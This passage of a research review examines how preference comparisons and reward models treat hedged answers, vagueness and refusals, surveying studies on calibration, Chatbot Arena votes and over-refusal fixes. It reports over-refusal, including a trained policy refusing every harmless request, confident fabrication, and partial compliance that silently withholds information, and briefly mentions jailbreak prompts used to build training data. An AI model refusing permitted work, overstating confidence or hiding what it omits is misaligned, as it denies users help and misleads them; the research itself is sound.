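| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 90.9% | 88.3% |

In the pairs, every judge did best when the correct response was plain, worse when it was emphatic and worst when it was hedged. So these judges also marked down emphasis, though less than hedging. Results for single answers mostly followed the same order, except that GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more of the hedged ones.

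Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o still rejected many correct hedged answers in the first task even though it had the reference answer. Some of those rejections may be defensible, since one hedge in the test reads "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge could reasonably take as a failure to answer.

The penalty for hedging was large enough to reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of comparisons with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, it won only 22.8%. When both responses carried a hedge, the judges were about as accurate as when neither did. A developer who wants a judge to compare substance can therefore give both answers the same hedging, although the judge then can't assess whether either hedge was appropriate.

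### Trained models

If a reward model gives hedged answers lower scores, the policy should learn to avoid hedging. Zhou and colleagues found that in the GPT-3 family, the version trained with RLHF produced more emphatic phrases than hedges, while the reverse was true of the base model and the model trained on example answers. Leng and colleagues compared two other models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO. They asked each to rate its confidence in its answers to common-sense questions. The ratings were fairly spread out before training and clustered near the top of the scale afterwards.

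Training can make a model more accurate as well as more confident, so high confidence isn't necessarily overconfidence. Leng and colleagues therefore measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. They say that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. When Llama3-8B answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, PPO lowered the error on four of six datasets. In a second run with the same reward model, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, and the error rose above its starting level on five of the six. This fits the earlier finding that reward models are biased towards high confidence scores, since that bias can only influence training if the answers contain such scores.

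*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the newest training experiment, used Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model that lost 27 points of accuracy when correct answers were hedged. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. With the ordinary reward, however, the trained model's stated confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels.

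Confidence rose only when the researchers also penalized length:

training reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100).

With λ at 4 or 8, answers became shorter and more confident. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Lamparth and colleagues explain that the penalty blocked one way of earning reward and pushed training towards another. A simpler cause may have contributed, which is that hedges make answers longer. At λ = 8, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points.

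A biased reward model therefore doesn't always produce a more confident policy. The policy in this experiment was already a finished chat model, so it may have had few hedges left to remove, and the training was short. But the result shows that a developer needs to measure the trained model's confidence as well as the reward model's preferences, since a change aimed at length can unintentionally affect honesty.

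### Is the comparison format to blame?

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that confident fabrication is a structural result of RLHF, because raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty. The essay offers no new data, and its claim about raters is stronger than the evidence above supports. Its conclusion also conflates raters' preferences with the limits of the comparison format. Even if raters always rejected hedges, the format would have recorded their choices correctly. A rater who prefers "I think it was 1871" can click on it as easily as on "It was 1871". DeVilling recommends collecting preference data that reward appropriate uncertainty, which assumes that preferences can express it.

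The judges' results are also evidence that pairwise comparison is not the cause. GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B gave hedged answers much lower scores when judging one answer at a time, so replacing comparisons with absolute ratings would not have avoided the problem.

Fitting a reward model to many comparisons can also penalise justified hedging. Suppose a model's dates for village stations are right 70% of the time, and a careful rater looks up each one. The rater chooses "It was 1871" over "It was probably 1871" when the date is right, and the hedged version when it is wrong. Each choice is sensible, and "probably" is a fair description of a 70% chance, but the hedge loses 70% of the comparisons. If the reward model can't distinguish right dates from wrong ones, it will learn a preference of log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, for the plain version, and a policy trained hard on that score will drop the hedge.

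The hedged answer loses in this example even though no one dislikes uncertainty. The fitting counts only how often each version wins, and when a claim is usually right, the version without the hedge wins more often. The count does not include how much worse a confident error is than an unnecessary hedge. If the dates were right only 30% of the time, the same raters and fitting would favour the hedged answer.

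### Corrections that use pairs

The strongest evidence that comparisons can reward a hedge comes from corrections that are themselves built from pairs. In their first method, called PPO-M, Leng and colleagues took existing comparisons and made two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They then continued training the reward model with the loss

−log σ[r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)] − log σ[r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)],

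in which both terms are ordinary Bradley–Terry losses. The first teaches the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on an answer that raters chose, and the second teaches the opposite for an answer they rejected. No new human labels are needed.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r̂ for the remaining text, and compares this with a running average Δ of recent rewards. If s is the stated confidence, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the new reward is

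r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − Δ) · (s − 0.5).

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer with a reward of 2 gets 2.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 if it states 0.1. An answer with a reward of 0 gets −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9, and 0.8 at 0.1. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer is better than average.

Both methods reduced calibration error. On the common-sense questions with direct answers, the error for Llama3-8B was 0.17 after ordinary PPO, 0.12 after PPO-M and 0.05 after PPO-C. Accuracy was 76% to 77% in all three cases. Scores on two tests of general chat ability changed little.

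The corrected models were still far from well calibrated. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, they answered only about one in nine correctly without written reasoning, and their calibration error stayed above 0.8. Leng and colleagues also measured how often the models stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. For Llama3-8B's direct answers, the corrected models scored between 0.49 and 0.61 across the six datasets. So the corrections mainly lowered confidence in all answers, and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

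The formulas help explain this. The PPO-C formula can be rearranged as r = Δ + 2s · (r̂ − Δ), which is linear in the stated confidence s. A model therefore does best by stating full confidence when it expects an above-average reward and no confidence when it expects a below-average one, and in neither case does it have a reason to report 70%. PPO-M's pairs contain only high and low scores, so the reward model doesn't learn from them what a middling score should mean either. Both methods also use raters' preferences or the reward model's scores as a stand-in for truth. If raters chose an invented date because it sounded informed, PPO-M trains the reward model to favor high confidence in it.

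Fein and colleagues corrected the reward model from the inside. They recorded its final internal state, a long list of numbers, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. The average difference between the two sets gives a direction p that represents hedging. For a new answer with internal state h, they subtract the part that lies along this direction:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the subtraction removes hedging's effect on the score. This eliminated almost all of the accuracy loss, as the last column of the earlier table shows, and left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%. After the correction, the reward models mostly scored plain wording higher on questions they could answer and hedged wording higher on questions they got wrong.

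Removing too much can do harm. In a second test, Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and measured how closely the label a reward model preferred correlated with its accuracy. Removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. When they removed half as much, Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation stayed at 0.35. Some of that model's preference for confident labels evidently reflected information about which answers were right.

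### Useful hedges and vague answers

Most of these tests add hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges don't indicate whether an answer is right. A reward model should give such hedges little weight, and it is a flaw if they outweigh correctness. Whether a hedge deserves a reward depends on which answers it is attached to.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how hedges affect whether people accept an AI's answers. When hedges were placed on only the wrong answers, and all of them, acceptance of those answers fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the right ones. When the system placed hedges by its own estimate of uncertainty, 69% of them fell on wrong answers. Acceptance of the hedged wrong answers fell from 57% to 41%, but acceptance of the hedged right answers fell from 87% to 49%. The samples were small and the overall effects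 of the system's own hedges were not statistically significant, but the pattern suggests that poorly placed hedges can do more harm than good.

People also learn whether an AI's hedges predict its mistakes. In a 50-round trivia game by Zhou and colleagues, the AI in one version was emphatic only when right and hedged only when wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of the emphatic answers and almost none of the hedged ones. In two other versions, the AI either hedged five correct answers or gave five wrong answers emphatically during the first 20 rounds. When its answers were later well calibrated, participants made the right decision 98% of the time after the needless hedges and 86% of the time after the confident errors. With 25 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but confident errors harmed later decisions more than needless hedges did.

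Vagueness is different from admitting uncertainty, and reward models err by favouring it too much rather than too little. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, define vagueness as making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. Their example of a vague answer, which says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", contains no hedge. The researchers made answers to research questions vaguer and asked people, reward models and AI judges which version they preferred. Both kinds of model favoured the vague version more often than people did, and the reward models disagreed with the majority of people in over half the cases.

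A reward model could therefore score "I think the station opened in 1871" below "Aldermere's railway reflects the wider growth of Victorian transport". A policy trained on such scores could learn to avoid specific claims without admitting doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may go unpenalised because they are harder to prove wrong. Their remedy also uses comparisons. They made rejected answers vaguer, paired them with the original chosen answers, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The models' disagreement with people over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, and their RewardBench scores barely changed.

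Instructions to raters can draw the same distinction. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives its AI rater a prompt that groups precisely expressed uncertainty with correct and confident answers. The prompt separately describes answers that express uncertainty "without specifying the exact area of doubt". By that standard, "The line reached the county in 1871, but I don't know when Aldermere's own station opened" is better than a general warning that the answer may contain errors.

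Rewarding every hedge would create the opposite problem. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, includes a safeguard against captions that win over the judge by hedging systematically. Each caption can include some uncertain phrases without penalty, with more allowed in longer captions. Each phrase beyond that limit multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases cut it by 39%. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the doubt is justified, so a caption of a blurred photograph could lose reward for accurately saying what can't be seen.

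## Do comparisons undervalue good refusals?

Raters may dislike hedges slightly, but they react strongly to refusals, some favouring them and others rejecting them. In 2022, crowdworkers comparing answers for Anthropic favoured refusals so much that the assistant trained on their choices became evasive. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who also compare answers in pairs but are answering a different question, choose a refusal on ethical grounds over an ordinary answer only about once in 25 votes.

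### Crowdworkers who rewarded evasion

Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons for its early assistant. In one, crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and chose the less harmful one.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report in *Constitutional AI* that the assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive responses to harmful prompts.

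The crowdworkers had not necessarily made a mistake, because "I can't help with that" contains nothing harmful and is a safe choice for anyone picking the less harmful answer. As Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless and completely useless. The helpfulness comparisons could have corrected for this, but crowdworkers made them in separate conversations, so for prompts that looked harmful, the reward model probably learned mostly from judgments of harm alone.

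Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that still declined harmful requests but explained its objections. They replaced the human harmlessness comparisons, in which crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies, with comparisons by an AI model that followed written principles. They also changed the instructions for the crowdworkers who evaluated the finished models, telling them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Bai and colleagues say this change is why the model trained on the human comparisons did not score further ahead of a model trained only to be helpful.

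### Refusals on Chatbot Arena

Arena gives its visitors no such instructions, and each visitor judges answers to their own prompt. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of their votes on single-prompt conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a classifier on them to label the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate.

In an ethical refusal, the model declines because the request is harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, it declines because of its own limits, so this category covers abstentions as well as answers such as "I don't have access to live gold prices." In a disclaimer, the model mentions an ethical or technical concern but still attempts the task.

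In a companion study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (2025), Pasch had two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, judge the same pairs. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each kind of answer won, lost and tied.

| Kind of answer | Arena visitors | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
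| Technical disclaimer | 30 / 39 / 31 | 43 / 48 / 9 | 44 / 53 / 3 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |

Visitors chose ethical refusals half as often as technical ones. When the other model gave a normal answer, ethical refusals won 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Many ties probably come from pairs in which both models refused, and some may be rejections of both answers, which these data don't record separately.

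Many of these losses may have been deserved. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects categories such as violence and illegal activity, did not flag 70% of the prompts that drew an ethical refusal. Some of those prompts asked for light-hearted jokes or ways to cheat in video games. A visitor who votes against an over-refusal gives the developer useful information.

The flagged prompts are a better test of whether visitors undervalue good refusals. Ethical refusals won 11% of votes and lost 43% on these prompts, compared with 7% and 55% on unflagged ones. On prompts flagged for illegal activity, they won 15%, lost 34% and tied 51%. So visitors were more tolerant when the reason for refusing was clear, but even on the illegal-activity prompts they voted against refusals more than twice as often as for them. If a developer fitted the Bradley–Terry model to those wins and losses, a refusal would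 score about 0.8 below the answers it faced. After training with β = 1, a policy that had refused half of such requests would refuse about 31%.

The flags are a rough guide, since the tool can flag a crime novelist's question and miss a subtle request for something dangerous. Still, it is unlikely that most refusals of flagged requests were wrong. Arena visitors are also poorly placed to judge these refusals, because they are voting on responses to their own requests.

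Longer ethical refusals also won more often. After Pasch controlled for the model and the competing answer, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with a rise of 9 percentage points in the win rate. Refusals closer in content to the prompt did slightly better. Pasch interprets this as a preference for refusals that give reasons or offer an alternative, though length is only an indirect measure of either.

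*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports a later experiment with a similar result, in which explanations raised users' average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. But users were still more satisfied with hallucinations than with refusals, so satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the model should have answered.

### AI judges and ethical refusals

Ethical refusals had a win rate of 31% when GPT-4o was the judge, almost four times their rate with visitors, and 27% when Llama 3 70B was. Pasch calls this a "moderation bias" and suggests that the models favour refusals because their training rewarded caution.

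The win rates exaggerate the difference, because both judges called far fewer ties than visitors did. If a visitor calls a tie between two ethical refusals and GPT-4o picks a winner, the ethical refusals' record gains one win and one loss, even if GPT-4o rates refusals no higher than the visitor does. GPT-4o's tie rate for ethical refusals was 22 percentage points below the visitors'. If those extra verdicts had split evenly, ethical refusals would have won 19% and lost 62%. They actually won 31% and lost 50%, so roughly half of the increase in wins comes from GPT-4o rating refusals more favourably than visitors did. For Llama 3 70B, the same calculation gives about a third.

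Regressions that account for the other answer's type lead to a similar conclusion. They estimate how many percentage points each kind of refusal takes off an answer's chance of winning.

| Judge | Ethical refusal | Technical refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors | −32 | −20 |
| GPT-4o | −12 | −20 |
| Llama 3 70B | −23 | −29 |

Visitors penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both AI judges penalized technical refusals more. GPT-4o penalized technical refusals at least as much as visitors did, and Llama penalized them more than visitors did. A developer who replaced human raters with one of these judges would therefore reward ethical refusals more, but would not increase the reward for "I don't know".

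Pasch does not say whether the visitors or the judges were right, and the data cannot show which, because nobody labelled the requests that the models should have refused. The judges' leniency toward refusals could correct the visitors' bias on dangerous requests but encourage over-refusal on harmless ones. Both judges are models from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

### What users do after a refusal

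Arena shows a refusal beside another answer, which might make the refusal look worse than it would alone. In ordinary use, people see one answer and either continue the conversation or leave. In *Refusal Aversion in the Wild* (*RAW*), Kireyev (2026) estimated how refusals affect that decision.

Simply comparing refused and answered requests would be misleading, because people who send risky prompts may leave early whatever the model replies. Kireyev's method instead relies on the randomness in how language models generate text. Given the same prompt twice, a model may refuse once and answer once, for reasons unrelated to the user. Public chat logs contain many identical or nearly identical prompts, so they include something close to a natural experiment.

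The logs came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a public demonstration site, and WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models through a free chatbot. Kireyev kept prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool scored above 0.01, a low threshold that removes only clearly harmless prompts. An AI judge decided whether the model's first reply was a refusal. The outcome Y was 1 if the user then sent another message and 0 if not.

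Most prompts have no exact duplicate, so the main estimate also adjusts for the prompt's content and moderation score, together called X. One statistical model predicts m(X), the chance that the user continues after an answer, and another predicts e(X), the chance that the language model refuses. With N refused conversations, the estimated effect of a refusal is

effect = (1/N) · { Σ over refused (Y − m(X)) − Σ over answered (e(X) / (1 − e(X))) · (Y − m(X)) }.

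The first sum measures how much less often users continued after a refusal than the model predicts they would have after an answer. The second corrects errors in that prediction, using the users who got an answer and giving the most weight to prompts the model usually refuses.

In one example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo contained the same request for an episode of a cartoon series. The model refused nine times and answered once. In one of the refused conversations, the user left. The predicted chance of that user continuing after an answer was 29%, so the conversation contributes −0.29 to the total. The user who got an answer also left, despite a predicted chance of continuing of 37%, and the correction adds back about 0.37. This keeps the method from attributing departures to the refusal when people who send that prompt tend to leave anyway.

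Kireyev studied 15 models and obtained 13 estimates precise enough to report as main results. Some models appear twice because Kireyev analysed both general WildChat traffic and a larger sample of risky prompts.

| Model and source | Effect of a refusal on continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
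| Vicuna-33b (LMSYS) | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| Vicuna-13b (LMSYS) | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, risky) | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b (LMSYS) | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini (WildChat, general) | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
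| GPT-4.1-mini (WildChat, risky) | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b, not trained as an assistant (LMSYS) | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (WildChat, risky) | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

Seven of the estimates show that refusals clearly reduced the share of users who sent another message, with relative drops of about a quarter to a half. By Kireyev's figures, a refusal from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 cut that share from about 34% to about 17%. The other six estimates are compatible with no effect.

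The adjustment made a big difference for some models. Before it, Koala-13b seemed to lose 21 points for refusing, compared with 3 afterwards. Kireyev notes that Pasch's Arena study made no such causal adjustment. The omission matters less for Arena, where the same person judges both answers to the same prompt.

An unmeasured feature of the prompts could still bias the estimates. The loss for Vicuna-13b also depends on the judge's definition of a refusal, since it shrank to −1.8 and was no longer significant when a second classifier labeled the responses. The other six losses remained significant, although those intervals did not account for users who appeared more than once.

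The outcome itself is harder to interpret. Someone who responds to a refusal by pasting the same prompt into a new conversation counts as having left. This may be common, since in the three largest WildChat samples about 80% of the closely matched pairs came from a single internet address. Continuing is not a sign of satisfaction, since 58% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% tried to pressure or trick the model into complying. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the one model with a sizeable positive estimate, 41% of the follow-up messages were empty, and sending an empty message often made the model produce what it had just refused.

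RAW is good evidence that refusals drive some users away even when they see no competing answer, so the side-by-side format isn't the only cause of the Arena result. But it doesn't separate justified refusals from over-refusals, so a user who accepts a justified refusal and closes the window counts as the same loss as one who leaves because the model wouldn't write a harmless story. Kireyev treats the loss of users as something for developers to weigh against the harm that refusals prevent.

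### Five ways to respond to the same request

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) varied both the user's motive and the type of response. In their study, 480 people in the United States each rated eight responses, for a total of 3,840 evaluations. Participants saw a neutral question and a motive to adopt for asking it. For example, they might ask "What methods are commonly used to prevent network intrusions?" as an IT specialist protecting a company or as someone hoping to break into one.

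GPT-4o wrote five responses to each question:

- A **direct refusal** declines without giving a reason.
- An **explained refusal** declines and gives a reason.
- A **redirection** declines and offers related information.
- **Partial compliance** gives general information without usable details and never mentions that anything is missing.
- **Full compliance** answers the question completely.

Half of the participants got full answers to their benign requests and one of the other four responses to their malicious ones. The other half got the reverse. Participants rated each response on seven-point scales, including one for satisfaction and one for ethical appropriateness. The averages below are sums of the regression coefficients that Zheng and colleagues report.

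| Response | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

Full compliance scored highest in every column, even for malicious requests. Across both motives, partial compliance scored 1.41 points lower than full compliance on satisfaction and 0.62 points lower on appropriateness. The gaps for direct refusal were more than twice as large, at 3.45 and 2.36 points.

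Participants in a study by Zheng and colleagues took motive into account, rating a direct refusal a full point more appropriate when the request was malicious. On average, participants with malicious motives also reacted less negatively to explained refusals and redirections than participants with benign ones. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that participants with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals. They base this on regression coefficients for combinations of motive and response, but the regression also included a term for whether the response suited the motive. Motive and response together determine that term, so the individual coefficients can't be interpreted separately, although their sums can.

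The study by Zheng and colleagues is informative about ambiguous requests, but it doesn't show that people approve of AI helping with harm, or how they would rate a refusal to give instructions for a poison. Participants saw questions like "How do vaccines work?", and the researchers made sure that no response contained harmful content. Refusing to explain vaccines to someone planning a misleading speech protects hardly anyone. Participants were also playing a role, and the appropriateness question asked them to consider helpfulness as well as harm.

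Partial compliance also has the drawback of withholding information while appearing to cooperate. The ratings don't reflect this, since participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal with an explanation (4.4 against 4.3). A developer who wants the model to be honest about what it leaves out might reasonably choose the explained refusal, despite the lower satisfaction.

Reward models ranked the responses very differently from people. Zheng and colleagues tested five strong reward models, along with GPT-4o as a judge, on their own neutral questions and 440 others that look harmful until the user gives context. When the prompt stated a malicious motive, several models ranked direct refusal first. People liked partial compliance second best, after full compliance, but the models often ranked it last among the four alternatives to full compliance. The models also disagreed with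 each other. On the harmful-looking questions, two of them ranked full compliance first whatever the motive.

These rankings could explain why the nine language models in the same study seldom used partial compliance. Newer models also seldom use it on harmful requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 harmful prompts. Across all models, 17% of responses complied fully and 4% partly, though a response counted as partial only if it delivered a recognizable part of the request. Most refusals gave an ethical reason, and Arena visitors liked ethical refusals least.

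### Pleasing the user and giving the right answer

A comparison between a refusal and a compliant answer can record either which answer the user would rather receive or which answer the model should have given, considering its possible effects on other people. For most requests these are the same answer, since a correct recipe, for example, is both what the user wants and what the model should provide. They differ when the user wants something that could hurt someone else.

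Suppose someone asks how to read a neighbour's email. Let u be the refusal's advantage over a helpful answer in pleasing the user, and v its advantage as the right thing to do. If the rater gives weight w to the second consideration, the preference strength is

r(refusal) − r(compliance) = (1 − w) · u + w · v.

Suppose, for illustration, that u = −2 and v = 3. A rater who mostly considers the user's wishes (w = 0.2) has a preference strength of −1, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the refusal a 27% chance of winning. A rater who gives more weight to the neighbour (w = 0.6) has a preference strength of +1, which raises the refusal's chance to 73%. With β = 1, a policy that initially refuses this request half the time would refuse it 27% of the time after training on the first rater's preferences and 73% of the time after training on the second's.

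The instructions largely determine w. Arena asks visitors which answer they prefer, so w is low. InstructGPT's developers raised w by putting harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in the final evaluations. Zheng and colleagues found a similar effect within one group of raters. When the motive was malicious, a direct refusal scored 3.0 points below full compliance on satisfaction but only 1.7 points below it on appropriateness.

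A question about harm alone doesn't measure v either. Suppose the user has forgotten the password to their own email account. Refusing to help is worse for the user and wrong, so u and v are both negative and the refusal should lose at any value of w. But a rater who considers only which answer could do less harm may choose the refusal, because recovery instructions could in principle help a thief. Anthropic's crowdworkers were given this kind of task in 2022, which left out the harm of not helping, whereas Arena's task leaves out harm to everyone except the user.

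If a developer pools comparisons made under different instructions, the reward model has no information about which question each rater was answering. In the email example, an equal mix of the two raters' comparisons would give a preference strength of zero, and the policy would keep refusing as often as before.

The developer can avoid this by asking the two questions separately, as Dai and colleagues did when they collected separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, or by telling all raters how to weigh them. Where possible, the raters should not include the person who made the request. Even then, raters often disagree about which requests a model should refuse, so the developer has to define a good refusal before raters can reliably reward one.

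## How can comparisons reward good refusals without causing over-refusal?

A reward model can learn to score refusals highly without learning which requests should be refused. This can happen even if raters make no mistakes, as in these three comparisons.

| Request | Answers compared | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| How do I read my neighbour's email? | A refusal and working instructions | The refusal |
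| How do I get back into my own email account? | Clear instructions and vague ones | The clear instructions |
| What should I cook this week? | Two menus | The more varied menu |

If a refusal wins the only comparison it appears in, a reward model can fit the data by giving a higher score to wording such as "I can't help with that", whatever the user asked. If the policy later gives that response to someone locked out of their own account, the reward model may score it above clear instructions for regaining access, because the data contains no comparison in which the refusal loses.

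Suppose a reward model's score depends only on whether an answer refuses, and refusals win three out of four comparisons with non-refusals. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when a refusal scores log 3 (about 1.10) higher than a non-refusal. A policy that initially refuses a harmless request 10% of the time would end up refusing it 25% of the time with β = 1, and 50% with β = 0.5.

How often refusals win also affects how much the reward model can lower its loss without using the request. If refusals always win, the model can bring the loss on those pairs close to zero from the wording alone. If they win three-quarters of the time, the lowest average loss it can reach from wording alone is 0.56. If they win half the time, that minimum is 0.69, which is no better than a coin flip, so the model can improve only by learning which requests call for a refusal.

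*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI added a small set of safety comparisons to a much larger set about helpfulness. The annotators knew the safety rules well and had detailed instructions, but the first policy trained on the combined data refused every harmless request in the test set, while getting a perfect score for safety.

Only a third of the harmless prompts in the safety data had a refusal among their low-ranked answers, so winning refusals outnumbered losing ones three to one. The reward model gave refusals of harmless requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons, but the other 99% came from conversations without unsafe requests and probably contained few refusals that could have corrected this.

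### Adding refusals that lose

Developers often have to add refusals to the candidate answers so that a refusal can win, but they can also add refusals that should lose, to discourage over-refusal. For every harmless prompt in the safety data, Mu and colleagues replaced one of the poorer answers with a refusal from a hand-made list of about 50, without changing the loss function or the raters' form. A policy trained on the corrected data no longer refused everything. In a human evaluation, it refused about 15% of harmless requests and produced no unsafe content.

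NVIDIA built the same balance into the reward-model data for Nemotron 3 Nano, a language model it released in December 2025.

| Request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A safe answer | An unsafe answer |
| Harmless | A normal, safe answer | A deliberate over-refusal |

The developers got unsafe answers by either asking a model directly or wrapping the request in a "jailbreak", text designed to get past a model's safety training. They got over-refusals by giving a model a harmless request with instructions to refuse it. They used five open models for variety, filtered the answers, and picked one pair per prompt at random.

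A reward model could still learn a shortcut if the good and bad refusals come from different sources. It might score refusals in the style of the instructions as bad and refusals in another style as good, again regardless of the request. One way to prevent this is to use the same refusal in both roles, so that its wording doesn't predict which answer wins. For example, "I can't help with that" would beat instructions for reading a neighbour's email and lose to instructions for recovering the user's own account.

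The harmless prompts also need to resemble the harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) traces over-refusal to the base model, which learns in pretraining to treat requests that only seem toxic as similar to requests that are. Training the model to refuse a toxic request therefore makes it more likely to refuse a harmless one that looks similar. The paper trains the model to tell the two kinds of request apart, and reports less over-refusal with no loss of safety. If this is right, comparisons in which a refusal loses are more useful when the request is about a locked email account than when it is about cooking.

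Developers who take their labels from users first need to separate justified refusals from false ones, since users tend to dislike both. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' reactions in ordinary conversations, uses an AI model to check whether each refused request was harmful. The refusal counts as correct if the request was harmful and as a false refusal otherwise.

### Working out the winner from rules

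Adding the right candidates doesn't help if the labels are wrong. Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, kept pairwise comparisons but used fixed rules to choose the winner, based on a language model's description of the request and the answers. Their method is called Symbolic Preference Labeling.

Llama 3.3 70B first records the topic of the request, whether it has an educational, historical or fictional framing, and whether it asks for a specific method or for steps. Its records for each answer include whether the answer refuses and whether it gives useful information. Eight hand-written rules turn these records into one of five verdicts, listed from best to worst:

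1. Helpful compliance
2. Justified refusal
3. Partial compliance (an answer that neither refuses nor gives useful information)
4. Unjustified refusal
5. Harmful compliance

The answer with the higher-ranked verdict wins. If a user asks how to read a neighbour's email, the topic is sensitive, so a refusal is justified and beats instructions, which count as harmful compliance. If the user asks about their own account, the topic should be benign, which makes a refusal unjustified and instructions helpful. The labeller abstains when no rule applies to an answer. Those pairs are dropped, as are pairs with two equal verdicts. Of 481 pairs, five were dropped for the first reason and 11 for the second, which left 465. In most of these, a helpful answer beat an unjustified refusal.

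Lyu and Rahmani used DPO to train Gemma-4-12B-it on these pairs, in five runs with different random seeds. They tested it on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 655 toxic prompts, all from *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal. *OR-Bench* gives the example of a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. The researchers also trained the model on the same pairs with labels from two other procedures.

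| Source of the labels | Pairs | Benign prompts refused | Toxic prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Rules, one description per request | 465 | 40.82% | 84.98% |
| Rules, a new description for each answer | 465 | 43.81% | 84.74% |
| Rules, one description per request | 443 | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| AI judge | 443 | 45.58% | 84.76% |

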